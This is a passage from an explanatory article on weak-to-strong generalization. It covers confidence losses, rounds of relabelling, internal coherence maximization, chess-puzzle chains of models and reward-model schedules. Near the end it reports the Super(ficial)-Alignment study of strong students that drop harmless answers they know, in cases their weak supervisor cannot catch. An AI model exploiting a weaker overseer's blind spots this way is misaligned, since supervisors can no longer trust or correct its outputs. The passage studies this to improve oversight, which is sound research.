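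Burns and colleagues checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, which can make a method look better than it would on a new task. To limit this, they tuned the settings on smaller models and eight datasets, and held out their largest model and about half the tasks. The gain at the largest gap is therefore unlikely to come from tuning alone. They still describe their methods as proofs of concept and do not yet recommend using them in practice.

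### Why the threshold needs a few known classes

The confidence loss is closely related to entropy minimization, which Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed in the mid-2000s for training on both labelled and unlabelled examples. Their method penalizes uncertain predictions, using the same penalty that appears in soft bootstrapping. Burns and colleagues tried this penalty directly, along with one based on the squared distance between the prediction and 0.5. Both penalties helped in early experiments with linear classifiers, but they generally did less well than the confidence loss in experiments that fine-tuned whole models.

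The direct penalties failed when one class was much more common than the other, or when the researchers left out the balancing step. A student can minimize a penalty on uncertainty without learning anything, by answering "positive" to everything with complete certainty. The threshold rules this out because it sets half the hardened predictions in every batch to 0. Burns and colleagues found that balancing made little difference for most tasks and pairs of models, but improved the results significantly in a few cases.

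Half is the right share only because they balanced the classes in their datasets. Even then, a random batch of 32 will rarely contain exactly 16 positives. By a simple calculation, a student with perfect predictions would have about two targets per batch pushed towards the wrong answer. The problem is worse in smaller batches because chance imbalances are proportionally larger.

For unbalanced data or more than two classes, Burns and colleagues recommend calculating each class's share from the supervisor's predictions. This reintroduces the supervisor's bias. Suppose 500 of 1,000 reviews are truly positive, and the supervisor labels all of them positive, along with 200 sarcastic negative reviews. The threshold would then class 70% of each batch as positive, which would include some negative reviews even if the student understood sarcasm.

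Chess moves have no such shares, because the label for a puzzle is a written move such as "Qxc1+", the legal moves differ from one position to the next, and nobody knows in advance how often each should be the answer. Chess puzzles also have no single probability to rank across a batch. Hard bootstrapping takes the most probable answer without a threshold, so it could be adapted to chess, but it would have no balancing step to prevent collapse. Longer text adds another difficulty, because two answers in different words may both be right.

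Burns and colleagues tried one variant that avoids the threshold. It multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a weak label of 0.35 and a student prediction of 0.8, "positive" gets 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 and "negative" gets 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13, so the target for "positive" is 0.28 ÷ 0.41, or 0.68. Because the calculation uses one example at a time, the researchers thought it might be adapted to generated outputs. In early experiments on two language tasks, the variant consistently beat ordinary training but fell well short of the confidence loss. Using the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of their product did not improve the results.

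The arithmetic gives a likely reason. The target of 0.68 is below the student's 0.8, so training still pushes the student towards the supervisor's answer, though only about a quarter as strongly as ordinary training would. The product target always lies on the weak label's side of the student's current prediction. The variant therefore weakens the penalty for disagreeing with the supervisor, whereas the confidence loss can reinforce the disagreement.

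*Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) derives a similar rule for combining a label with a finished model's prediction before the next round of training. The rule assumes that every label had the same chance of being flipped. If that chance is 20%, a negative label divides the model's odds of "positive" by 4, so odds of 9 to 1 would become 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. The rule is optimal for random flips, but a weak supervisor's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of example. Using one flip rate for all of them would therefore give some labels too much weight and others too little.

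### Tests and variants from 2025 and 2026

Later tests with smaller models found much smaller gains. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, used GPT-2 models of different sizes to predict which of two replies is less harmful. They trained on only 4,000 weak labels, in batches of 16, and the confidence loss brought a modest improvement.

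In a broader comparison by an overlapping team, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested six pairs of models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on judging both harmlessness and helpfulness. The confidence loss beat ordinary training in 7 of the 12 cases. It did worse in the other five, all on harmlessness, where ordinary training was already at least 93% accurate. In nine cases the difference was under half a percentage point. The two largest gains, of 1.7 and 1.3 points, were on helpfulness with the largest student. The gaps between supervisor and student were far smaller than the largest in the original experiments, so the results fit the earlier finding that the loss helps most when the gap is wide, but they do not confirm the jump to 80%.

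Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for encouraging confidence. They prove an upper bound on the student's error that includes the average entropy of its predictions, so making the student more confident lowers this bound if the other terms stay the same. But those terms also change during training, and entropy is equally low whether the student is confidently right or confidently wrong. *From Linear to Nonlinear* leaves analysis of the confidence loss itself to future work.

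Several variants let the weight vary. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes earlier work on a loss that adjusts the balance between supervisor and student during training, and on another that uses several weak models. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) uses an adaptive weight to train a model on 700,000 machine-labelled video pairs. Comparing two videos suits a confidence loss better than chess does, because the comparison has only a few possible answers.

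Both teams got better results from reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of target and prediction in the formula. Yao and colleagues found that using it instead of ordinary cross-entropy in the confidence loss consistently improved accuracy. Xu and colleagues used it only for examples where the supervisor's confidence was low, with ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. This combination beat ordinary training in all 12 cases and the confidence loss in 11. Xu and colleagues add that their method avoids the careful tuning that the confidence loss needs for its warm-up period.

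However, reverse cross-entropy pushes the student towards confidence in the supervisor's answer rather than its own. A weak label of 0.35 favours "negative", so the prediction with the lowest penalty is 0. Under the confidence loss, the same example has a target of 0.8375 if the student's prediction is above the threshold. Used alone, reverse cross-entropy therefore sharpens the supervisor's labels without changing which answer they favour, and Yao and colleagues caution that it may amplify the supervisor's biases.

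## Relabelling a whole dataset with one student, round by round

Self-training in rounds changes the labels only between training runs. The targets stay fixed while a student trains, so an operator can inspect the new labels before another model learns from them. A careful round has five steps:

1. Split the weakly labelled dataset into several parts, called folds, keeping related examples together.
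2. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of the pretrained student on the labels of all the other folds.
3. Have that copy predict the answers for the fold it did not train on.
4. Replace the old labels with these predictions, or combine the two.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained student on the whole set of new labels.

Another round repeats the steps with the new labels in place of the weak ones. The simplest version skips the folds, so one student trains on every example and then relabels all of them.

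### Held-out folds or the same data

Held-out folds stop a student from repeating labels it has memorised, because each copy labels only examples it wasn't trained on. They also require more computing. With three folds, every round takes four fine-tuning runs, while without folds each round after the first student takes one. Each copy that makes labels also learns from only two-thirds of the data.

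Folds don't protect against systematic errors. If the supervisor marks sarcastic reviews as positive, it does so in every fold, and each copy can learn the mistake from the folds it trains on.

Relabelling the same data can work if the student has not memorised much of it. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photos whose labels had been randomly corrupted to protect privacy. In the noisiest version, only 32.6% of the given labels were correct, compared with 59.3% of the network's predictions on the same photos. Stopping training early limits memorisation, but the researchers chose when to stop using 5,000 correctly labelled photos, which an operator with only weak labels would not have.

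With less noise and a hundred classes, the predictions were slightly less accurate than the labels (66.5% against 68.1%). A network retrained on those predictions still did a little better on test photos than the first network (57.0% against 55.8%). Less accurate labels therefore do not always produce a less accurate student, and the break-even condition concerns the accuracy of the labels.

### Hard or soft labels, all or some

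Soft labels keep the student's uncertainty, but a new copy that fits them exactly reproduces the old student, so any improvement must come from an imperfect fit. Hard labels train the next student to be more confident than the last, which helps only where the last student was right. Soft labels are therefore more cautious if the student's probabilities are reliable. For a chess move or a written answer, a hard label is often the only practical choice.

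The operator can also retrain the student only on examples where its prediction matches the given label. In the noisiest CIFAR-100 test, Das and colleagues raised accuracy from 23.5% to 24.4% by retraining on all the predictions, and to 30.0% by retraining only on the matching photos. Those photos made up about 11% of the training set, but 76% of their labels were right. Random label errors rarely match the student's predictions, especially with a hundred classes. But if a student has learned a weak supervisor's systematic errors, its predictions will match those wrong labels, and they will pass the filter.

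### The theory of retraining on predicted labels

Das and colleagues also prove that full replacement can help, in a simple setting. A straight boundary separates two classes perfectly, with a gap on either side, and each label has the same probability p of being flipped. The first classifier is an average of the n training examples, each multiplied by its label, which is +1 or −1:

first classifier = (1/n) × Σ (given label × example)

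The second classifier uses the same formula, with the first classifier's predictions in place of the given labels. Randomly flipped labels partly cancel in the first average, so the first classifier is usually right about examples far from the boundary, even when their given labels were wrong. The second average therefore contains fewer wrong labels.

The advantage is greatest when the labels are nearly random. The bounds on the two classifiers' errors shrink exponentially, and the exponent contains (1 − 2p)² for the first classifier and 1 − 2p for the second. At p = 0.45, these are 0.01 and 0.1. The proof requires p to be close to one half and enough examples for the first classifier to be more accurate than its labels. The number of examples required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)², apart from a logarithmic factor, so going from p = 0.4 to p = 0.45 roughly quadruples it.

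The gap between the classes matters too. In an illustration that held the noise and number of examples fixed, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the classes were far apart but did not improve it when they were close together.

### The best rule for combining label and prediction

Full replacement throws away the old label, although even a noisy label carries some evidence. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, whose use of a single flip rate the previous section described, derives the combination that minimises the next model's error in linear models with two classes. The version for practical use works with the model's raw score z for an example, before the model converts it to a probability. The odds that the true answer is "positive" are:

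odds = (π₊/π₋) × ((1 − p)/p)^y × exp[(z − μ₋)²/(2σ₋²) − (z − μ₊)²/(2σ₊²)]

Here π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the two classes, and y is +1 if the old label is positive and −1 if it is negative. The operator fits two bell curves to the scores on the training set, which gives the means μ₊ and μ₋ and the variances σ₊² and σ₋². The new target is the soft label with these odds. Bayes' rule also requires a factor of σ₋/σ₊, which the published formula omits. The omission has no effect when the two curves are equally wide.

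Suppose the classes are equally common, the curves have means of 2 and −2, and both variances are 4. An example has a score of 1 and a negative label. The score alone gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of "positive". If 45% of labels are wrong, the negative label reduces this to 2.2 to 1, and the target is 0.69. If only 20% are wrong, the odds fall to 0.68 to 1 and the target is 0.40, which favours the old label.

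A score should not count a label twice, once directly and once through a model trained on it. In the theoretical version, a correction at each step removes the model's dependence on the label, which has the same effect as drawing fresh data for every round. In practice, predicting on held-out folds reduces the double counting.

The researchers tested the practical rule by training a linear layer on top of a fixed image network, with 45% of labels flipped at random. The two tasks were detecting pneumonia in medical images and telling photos of pho from photos of ramen. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs.

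| Rule | Pneumonia, 1 round | Pneumonia, 10 rounds | Soups, 1 round | Soups, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 64.6% | 64.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Replace every label | 67.2% | 68.1% | 61.3% | 62.6% |
| Keep only agreeing examples | 68.3% | 70.0% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Combine label and prediction | 65.1% | 71.4% | 60.5% | 76.6% |

The combined rule was the worst of the three after one round and the best after ten, so a short trial would have led to the wrong choice. According to the theory, a poor initial model improves from round to round under the optimal rule, but one that starts out good enough can get worse.

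### Restarting, continuing and the number of rounds

If each round restarts from the pretrained model, old mistakes can reach the next student only through the labels. Continuing with the same model takes less compute, but its weights still reflect what it learned from labels the operator has since replaced.

In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) kept training the same model from round to round. They started with a few correctly labelled recordings and used a speech generator to label the rest by emotion or by which words the speaker stressed. The model trained for 3, 10 or 50 passes through the data between relabellings. Ten passes were the most reliable. With 50, the labels got worse on both tasks. When 1% of the stress data had correct labels, the F1 score, which combines missed and false labels on a scale from 0 to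 1, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24.

For the final model, they picked the round with the most accurate labels on held-out data and trained a new model from scratch on that round's labels. This keeps the better labels but discards the weights built up over the rounds. It is a sensible compromise, although they did not compare it with restarting the model in every round.

The best number of rounds varied by task. Emotion labels improved most in the first round, while stress labels improved more slowly. Relabelling brought no benefit when 20% of the data had correct labels, and it did not improve emotion labels when only 50 recordings had correct labels. Wu and colleagues' linear analysis also gives no fixed best number, so the operator has to find it by experiment.

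### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out folds in a method that starts without a supervisor. The method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another. This idea is close to the coherence account of Qiu and colleagues.

Mutual predictability measures how well the labels fit together. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their labels and gives a probability to this example's label. The measure is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It has an obvious loophole, because a set in which every label is "true" is very predictable. A consistency check therefore counts pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum. The full score is:

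score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

In this formula, α sets the balance between the two parts, and Wen and colleagues used values from 20 to 50. The original algorithm starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor solutions.

The labelled examples have to fit into the model's prompt, which rules out large datasets of long texts. A scalable version uses fine-tuning instead. Suppose the data are 4,500 pairs of replies to users' questions. Each pair appears in both orders with the claim "the first reply is better", which makes 9,000 true-or-false examples. One round in three folds runs like this:

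1. The pretrained student labels all 9,000 examples, and the program removes contradictions. This happens only before the first round.
2. The program divides the examples at random into three folds of 3,000, keeping both orders of a pair in the same fold.
3. One model trains on the 6,000 labels in folds 2 and 3 and relabels fold 1. A second trains on folds 1 and 3 and relabels fold 2. A third trains on folds 1 and 2 and relabels fold 3.
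4. The program checks each pair again. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, both claims cannot hold. The more confident answer stays, and the other becomes "false".
5. The program merges the three folds into 9,000 new labels and trains a model on all of them.

Measuring mutual predictability exactly would take 9,000 fine-tuned models, one for each left-out example. Leaving out a whole fold reduces this to three. (The paper's text gives the number of runs as examples divided by folds, which would be 3,000, but its algorithm trains one model per fold.)

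The published algorithm also starts the next round from the model in step 5, so from the second round on, each fold model has already trained on labels for the examples it is about to relabel. Restarting the fold models from the pretrained student each round keeps their predictions held out.

Because the first labels come from the student, Wen and colleagues describe the method as ignoring weak supervision altogether. Step 1 could use the weak supervisor's labels instead, but Wen and colleagues did not test this. In preliminary runs of the original algorithm, labelling every example at the start, either at random or with the untrained student's answers, often trapped the search in a poor solution. Starting with a complete set of weak labels might do the same.

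### How good the student's own labels were

Wen and colleagues tested the original, one-at-a-time algorithm with Llama 3 models on four tasks: judging solutions to school maths problems, spotting false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table compares models fine-tuned on three kinds of labels.

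| Task | Student's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Better reply | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per pair) |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Before training, the models often did no better than guessing on the first three tasks, even with a carefully written prompt. On the gender task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Weak-to-strong methods are meant for this kind of case, and here the student did better without the human labels.

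In tests that put the examples in the prompt, the student's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. A weak supervisor's errors, by contrast, did more harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues suspect the difference is because the student's own labels, including the mistakes, match its understanding of the task.

They then used the scalable version to label 5,000 pairs of replies with Claude 4 Sonnet and train a reward model, which scores replies. An assistant trained by reinforcement learning on these scores matched, on average, one trained with high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so this comparison is not an independent measure of quality. When Wen and colleagues compared the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better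 on average. On two difficult test sets it reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance.

The method fails when the intended concept is not salient to the student. In a test built to show this, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method scored no higher than chance. The method can also give every example the same label, which almost always happened on the task of comparing replies when the consistency check was left out. Because the labels draw only on what the student has already learned, they cannot teach it a skill it lacks.

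### Open-model tests on 21 datasets

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tested relabelling with a weak supervisor still in place. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The group used 25 language datasets, most of them from the original weak-to-strong experiments. Four were too easy to be informative, and on all of the other 21, a student trained on weak labels beat its supervisor.

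The team had the student relabel its own training set, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, a method they called strong-to-strong training. They reasoned that even a copy that imitated these labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student, and that it might fit the supervisor's errors less closely. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement.

The setup of the tests may have hidden a benefit from relabelling. The students relabelled the same examples they had trained on, without folds. They also trained with the confidence loss by default, so the rounds had to improve on a method that already mixed in the student's predictions. The team also warns that over many rounds the student might settle on whatever distinction it finds easiest to learn, even one unrelated to the task.

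Changing the relabelling method did not help. The team fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the student's activations and used the probes' predictions as new labels, but the results were poor on many datasets. Using the probes to remove suspicious examples also did worse than ordinary training. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant.

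EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, another round can recover little more. The team adds that the results may not hold for larger models, where Burns and colleagues found much bigger gains from the confidence loss.

### A recent schedule for reward models

Repeated relabelling has helped when trusted labels stay in the training data. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) train reward models to predict individual users' preferences. Each user has compared only a few pairs of replies, but there is a large shared pool of unrated replies.

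In the first round, the model trains on the human comparisons alone. For each user, the program then works out how scores relate to that person's choices and converts the score of each unrated reply into a probability that the user would like it. With a threshold of 0.8, replies above 0.8 get the label "good", those below 0.2 get "bad", and the program leaves out the rest. In each later round, the trainable part of the model restarts from random values and learns from both sources:

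loss = α × loss on human comparisons + (1 − α) × loss on the model's labels + a small centring penalty

The main experiments, some of which used simulated users, gave the comparisons a weight α of 0.6 to 0.8. After each round, the program replaces all of the model's labels but keeps the comparisons unchanged. Restarting takes little compute because the program trains only a small layer on top of a fixed language model.

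The method needed the centring penalty. A comparison shows only which of two replies to the same question should score higher. Scores of 101 and 100 for one question and 1 and 0 for another get both comparisons right, but no single threshold separates the better reply from the worse one in both pairs. The penalty pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. On two datasets, with two settings each, adding the model's labels with the penalty raised accuracy for users in the training data by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Without the penalty, the same labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. For new users, the gain with the penalty was at most 0.6 points.

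A further test used simulated users, whose preferences came from the scores of existing reward models. The test flipped 20% of their comparisons at random, which brings the set-up closer to weak supervision. Relabelling then raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. The gain fell from 3.2 points to 0.7 when all the unrated replies came from language models that had written none of the replies the simulated users compared.

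## Passing labels up a chain of larger models: chess puzzles

Repeated relabelling with one student stops helping once most of the remaining errors are ones the student has learned. In a chain, each model labels new examples for a larger one, which may be capable enough to correct mistakes its predecessor could not. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, where every position has a known answer that a small model often misses.

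### Writing the best move as text

The puzzles come from the chess website Lichess. Each has a position from the middle of a game and a sequence of best moves that solves it. The model has to find only the first move. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021), which prepared Lichess puzzles for machine learning, describes the answer as the single best move according to a strong chess engine, a program that analyses positions. In that version, the input was an image of the board, and the network marked the squares where the move starts and ends.

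Burns and colleagues turned the task into text. The model reads the moves of the game so far, in standard chess notation, and writes the next one. In one easy puzzle, the list ends with White moving a rook to c1. The correct answer is "Qxc1+", which means Black's queen captures the rook and gives check. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the puzzle's listed solution. Most positions allow dozens of legal moves, so guessing rarely works.

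The models' pretraining data included many chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. Those games record the moves people played, including their mistakes, so fine-tuning on puzzles has to shift the model from predicting the move a person might play to predicting the best move.

The official answers in the Lichess dataset are not perfect. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used the chess engine Stockfish to check a small model's moves that a separate filter had rated as reliable but the dataset counted as wrong. Stockfish often scored these moves higher than the official answers, so exact matching marks some good moves as errors.

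### The 2023 chain

The experiment used four models of increasing size:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest model on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. This was the supervisor.
2. The supervisor answered 50,000 new puzzles, and a larger pretrained model trained on its answers.
3. That student answered another 50,000 new puzzles, and a still larger pretrained model trained on those answers.
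4. The third model answered a further 50,000, and the largest model trained on them.

The whole procedure uses 205,000 puzzles, including 5,000 for testing, but only 55,000 of them need correct answers. Each model makes five passes through its training puzzles, in batches of 32, with no early stopping. It produces labels by greedy decoding, writing the most probable next piece of text at every point. Each step uses new puzzles, so a model cannot pass on labels it has memorised.

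For comparison, Burns and colleagues also trained students of each size directly on a small supervisor's labels. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student could recover more than 40% of the gap. With the smallest supervisors, it recovered almost nothing, and accuracy stayed flat as the student grew. For any given supervisor, PGR fell with student size, whereas on the language tasks it rose.

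Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on chess too. But a chess student can disagree by replacing one wrong move with another, and the extra disagreements did not always raise overall accuracy.

With the chain, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of reaching a plateau, and the improvement over direct training was greatest for the largest students. The final student trained on 50,000 labels either way, so it did not benefit from a larger training set. But the chain as a whole used 150,000 weakly labelled puzzles, three times as many as direct training. A stricter test would give the directly trained student 150,000 as well, although more labels from the same weak supervisor could also make the supervisor's errors easier to learn.

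### The arithmetic of step size

An invented example shows how the gains add up. Suppose four models would solve 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% of the puzzles if they trained on correct answers. The smallest model, at 20%, is the supervisor. The PGR values below follow the pattern in the chess results, where PGR is higher when the gap between models is small.

| Training step | Supervisor | Student's ceiling | PGR | Student |
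|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 20% | 65% | 0.10 | 24.5% |
| Chain, step 1 | 20% | 35% | 0.50 | 27.5% |
| Chain, step 2 | 27.5% | 50% | 0.40 | 36.5% |
| Chain, step 3 | 36.5% | 65% | 0.35 | about 46.5% |

The chain recovers 59% of the original gap, although no single step recovers more than half of its own gap. Each student falls short of its ceiling and then supervises the next model, so the gap widens from 15 points to 22.5 and then 28.5. The example therefore assumes a lower PGR at each step.

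The chain also gives the largest model better labels. About 18,250 of its 50,000 labels are correct, compared with about 10,000 in the single large step. Even if the last student only matched its supervisor's 36.5% accuracy, it would still be well ahead of the directly trained model.

A rearrangement of the PGR formula gives the general condition:

student accuracy = ceiling − (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

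The ceiling is the same for both routes because the final model is the same. A chain therefore produces a better final student if its last supervisor is more accurate than the original one and its last step has at least as high a PGR as the single large step would. If small steps recover a smaller share of the gap than large ones, the chain can do worse. In this example, three steps with a PGR of 0.25 each bring the final student to 39%, while one large step with a PGR of 0.5 would bring it to 42.5%.

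### Why small steps can help: gradual self-training

A theory from a neighbouring problem explains how labels can survive several small changes but not one large one. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied classifiers whose data change over time. In gradual self-training, a classifier labels data that differ slightly from what it trained on, a new classifier trains on those labels, and the process continues until it reaches the target data. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each step as:

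hₜ = the classifier f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), hₜ₋₁(x)) over the examples x in dataset t

Here hₜ₋₁ is the previous classifier and ℓ is the penalty for departing from its labels.

In one test, a classifier had to tell whether American high-school portraits showed boys or girls. After training on labelled photos from 1905 to 1935, it was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but only 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photos raised this to 77%. Gradual self-training, which worked forward through 14,000 unlabelled photos from the years between, raised it to 84%. The difference was larger for handwritten digits that started nearly upright and ended up rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, where direct self-training reached 33% and gradual self-training reached 88%. Pooling all the unlabelled digits instead of taking them in order reached only 38%, so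 access to the intermediate images was not enough.

The explanation depends on the margin, the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest examples on either side. If every example moves by less than the margin, a classifier that labelled them all correctly before will still do so, and the next classifier can learn from those labels and have a full margin again. If the examples move further in one step, many can cross the boundary and get the wrong label.

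When the classifier starts with some errors, they can multiply. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability:

new loss ≤ [2/(1 − ρR)] × old loss + best possible loss + a term that shrinks as data increase

The loss in this formula is never smaller than the error rate. The margin is 1/R, and ρ is the furthest any example has to move from one dataset to the next. If examples move by half the margin, ρR is 0.5 and the old loss can grow fourfold in one step.

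This creates a trade-off in the number of steps. If the data move by three margins in total, taking three steps makes each shift equal to the whole margin, and the theorem gives no guarantee. With four steps, ignoring the last two terms, the guaranteed limit is 4,096 times the original loss. It falls to 3,125 times with five steps, then rises to about 36,000 times with ten. These limits are too loose to help choose a real schedule, and the experiments did far better. But Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow exponentially with the number of steps.

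Unlike this setting, the chess chain draws its puzzles from the same source at every step and changes the model instead of the data. When the data don't change, the theory gives no reason to expect extra rounds to help, and it allows for errors to accumulate slowly. The theory supports the chain only by analogy, in that a labeller is most useful to a learner that is not too far from it.

A failed experiment suggests how the analogy might break down. The researchers mixed a growing share of fully rotated digits into the upright ones, instead of rotating all the digits gradually. Each dataset was similar to the one before, but any digit that changed still turned by about 55 degrees at once. Gradual self-training then reached 33.5%, hardly better than the direct method. Model sizes could have the same problem. If the ability to solve a kind of puzzle appears suddenly at one size, even a chain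 of closely spaced models would include one large jump in ability.

Kumar and colleagues also found that the method needed hard labels and regularization (restrictions that stop a model from simply fitting its training labels). In one comparison on rotated digits, accuracy was 84% with both, 46% without regularization and 44% with soft labels. Without hard labels and regularization, the new classifier can satisfy the training objective by giving the same answers as the old one. Regularization was still needed with more data. The chess chain also used hard labels, and the larger student at each step has new knowledge to draw on, but its training objective does not reward it for disagreeing with its supervisor.

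### Language tasks and reward models

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues found that chains gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on the ChatGPT preference data. They attribute this to how PGR changes as the gap between supervisor and student widens. On chess, PGR from direct training fell, so it made sense to divide the gap into smaller steps. On the other tasks, PGR rose or stayed roughly constant, so smaller steps had no clear advantage.

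This explanation works well where PGR rises with the gap, because each small step then recovers a smaller share of its gap than the large step does. It is less complete where PGR is constant. By the formula above, a chain with the same PGR at every step should still do better than direct training, since its later supervisors are more accurate. The predicted gain may have been too small to detect. For example, with hypothetical ceilings of 60%, 64%, 68% and 72% and a PGR of 0.1 at every step, direct training reaches 61.2% and the chain reaches 62.2%.

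The later steps of a chain may also recover less than tests of single steps suggest. Those tests used supervisors trained on correct answers, but every supervisor after the first in a chain has trained on weak labels, so it makes some errors that the next student may also learn easily. An operator who wants to predict the result of a chain should therefore measure the later steps with supervisors produced by that chain.

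### Worse than no training

A student can outperform its supervisor and still be worse than it was before training on the supervisor's labels. The models' earlier training had included many chess games, so they could solve some puzzles zero-shot, with no training on puzzle labels, and larger models solved more. Burns and colleagues found that some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did zero-shot.

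PGR can be positive even when training has made the student worse, because the formula leaves out the student's zero-shot accuracy. Suppose the largest model in the invented example solves 30% of the puzzles zero-shot. After one large step it solves 24.5%, which gives a PGR of 0.10 but is 5.5 points lower than before training. The chain's 46.5% is higher than both the supervisor's accuracy and the student's zero-shot accuracy. If the student's zero-shot answers are already better than the supervisor's, the operator can also start from the student's own labels.

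### A second attempt with newer models

The 2023 results come from the GPT-4 family, whose models are now several generations old. Other researchers have since tried chains on longer written answers, while Uzunoğlu and colleagues returned to chess with openly available models. Their main chain used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The supervisor solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. The table compares students trained on unfiltered labels with students trained on the same number of correct answers.

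| Student | One step from the smallest model | Chain | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.0% | 30.1% | 36.2% |
| 8 billion | 33.7% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| 14 billion | 38.1% | 39.1% | 40.0% |

The chain beat direct training at every size, but two of the three gains were a point or less. A version that also filtered the labels did much better, reaching 48.2% with the largest student. Direct training from the smallest model had left little room for improvement. By the PGR formula, it recovered 69% of the gap for the 4-billion student, 89% for the 8-billion one and 94% for the largest. PGR rose with student size, as it had on the language tasks in 2023, and the chain again brought only small gains. The result therefore fits the explanation of Burns and colleagues, even though the task is chess.

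Several things changed at once, so it is unclear why direct training worked so much better this time. These models read a list of the pieces on the board, whereas the earlier ones read the moves of the game. The new models solved none of the puzzles before training, so there was no zero-shot ability for bad labels to damage. The ceilings were also close together, since the largest student scored only 3.8 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one even when both were trained on correct answers.

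Uzunoğlu and colleagues built their chain only with Qwen3, because they wanted to start from the weakest supervisor they had. OLMo2, another model family in the same study, would have been a harder test. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student reached 38.3% when trained on labels from a supervisor at 28.5%, and 54.5% when trained on correct answers. That is a PGR of 0.38, so a chain would have had 16 points left to recover.

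### An intermediate model and errors the supervisor cannot see

Accuracy doesn't measure whether the supervisor could notice the remaining errors. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* with models that learn to prefer harmless replies. A weak model picked the less harmful reply in each of 4,000 pairs, and a stronger model trained on its choices. The stronger model also trained on 4,000 human-labelled pairs that rewarded helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. The researchers wanted to know where the stronger model gave up harmlessness for helpfulness.

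They count a model as knowing the answer for a pair if, after training on correct labels, it gives the harmless reply a score of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then collect the pairs that a student trained only on harmlessness gets right and a student with both goals gets wrong. The deception score is the share of these lost pairs for which the strong model knows the answer and the weak model does not:

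deception score = lost pairs known to the strong model but not the weak one ÷ all lost pairs

If the student loses 200 pairs because of the second goal and 80 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.4. The researchers worry most about these errors because the student could have avoided them and the supervisor would struggle to catch them. In their experiments, the score generally rose with the difference in ability between the two models, which gave them a reason to try a model of intermediate ability.

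The final student was always Mistral 7B. The weak supervisors came from the older GPT-2 and OPT families, and for each one Yang and colleagues tried every available model of intermediate ability. Adding an intermediate model improved the final student's accuracy on harmlessness and consistently lowered the deception score. They suggest that the intermediate model knows the answer in some cases where the weak model does not, which makes errors in those cases less likely. Deception scores remained substantial, and they describe the benefit as limited.

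Accuracy had plenty of room to improve. When students trained directly on the choices of the two smallest GPT-2 models, without the conflicting goal, they did worse than their supervisors. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so the consistent direction of the results is more informative than the size of any one difference.

Despite its name, the score measures where errors occur and cannot show that a student is concealing anything. Because it is a proportion, it can fall while the number of hidden errors rises. If an intermediate model changed the result from 80 hidden errors among 200 lost pairs to 90 among 300, the score would drop from 0.4 to 0.3. Someone using a chain to reduce hidden errors should therefore count them as well as calculate their share.

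## Choosing which labels to keep, replace or drop

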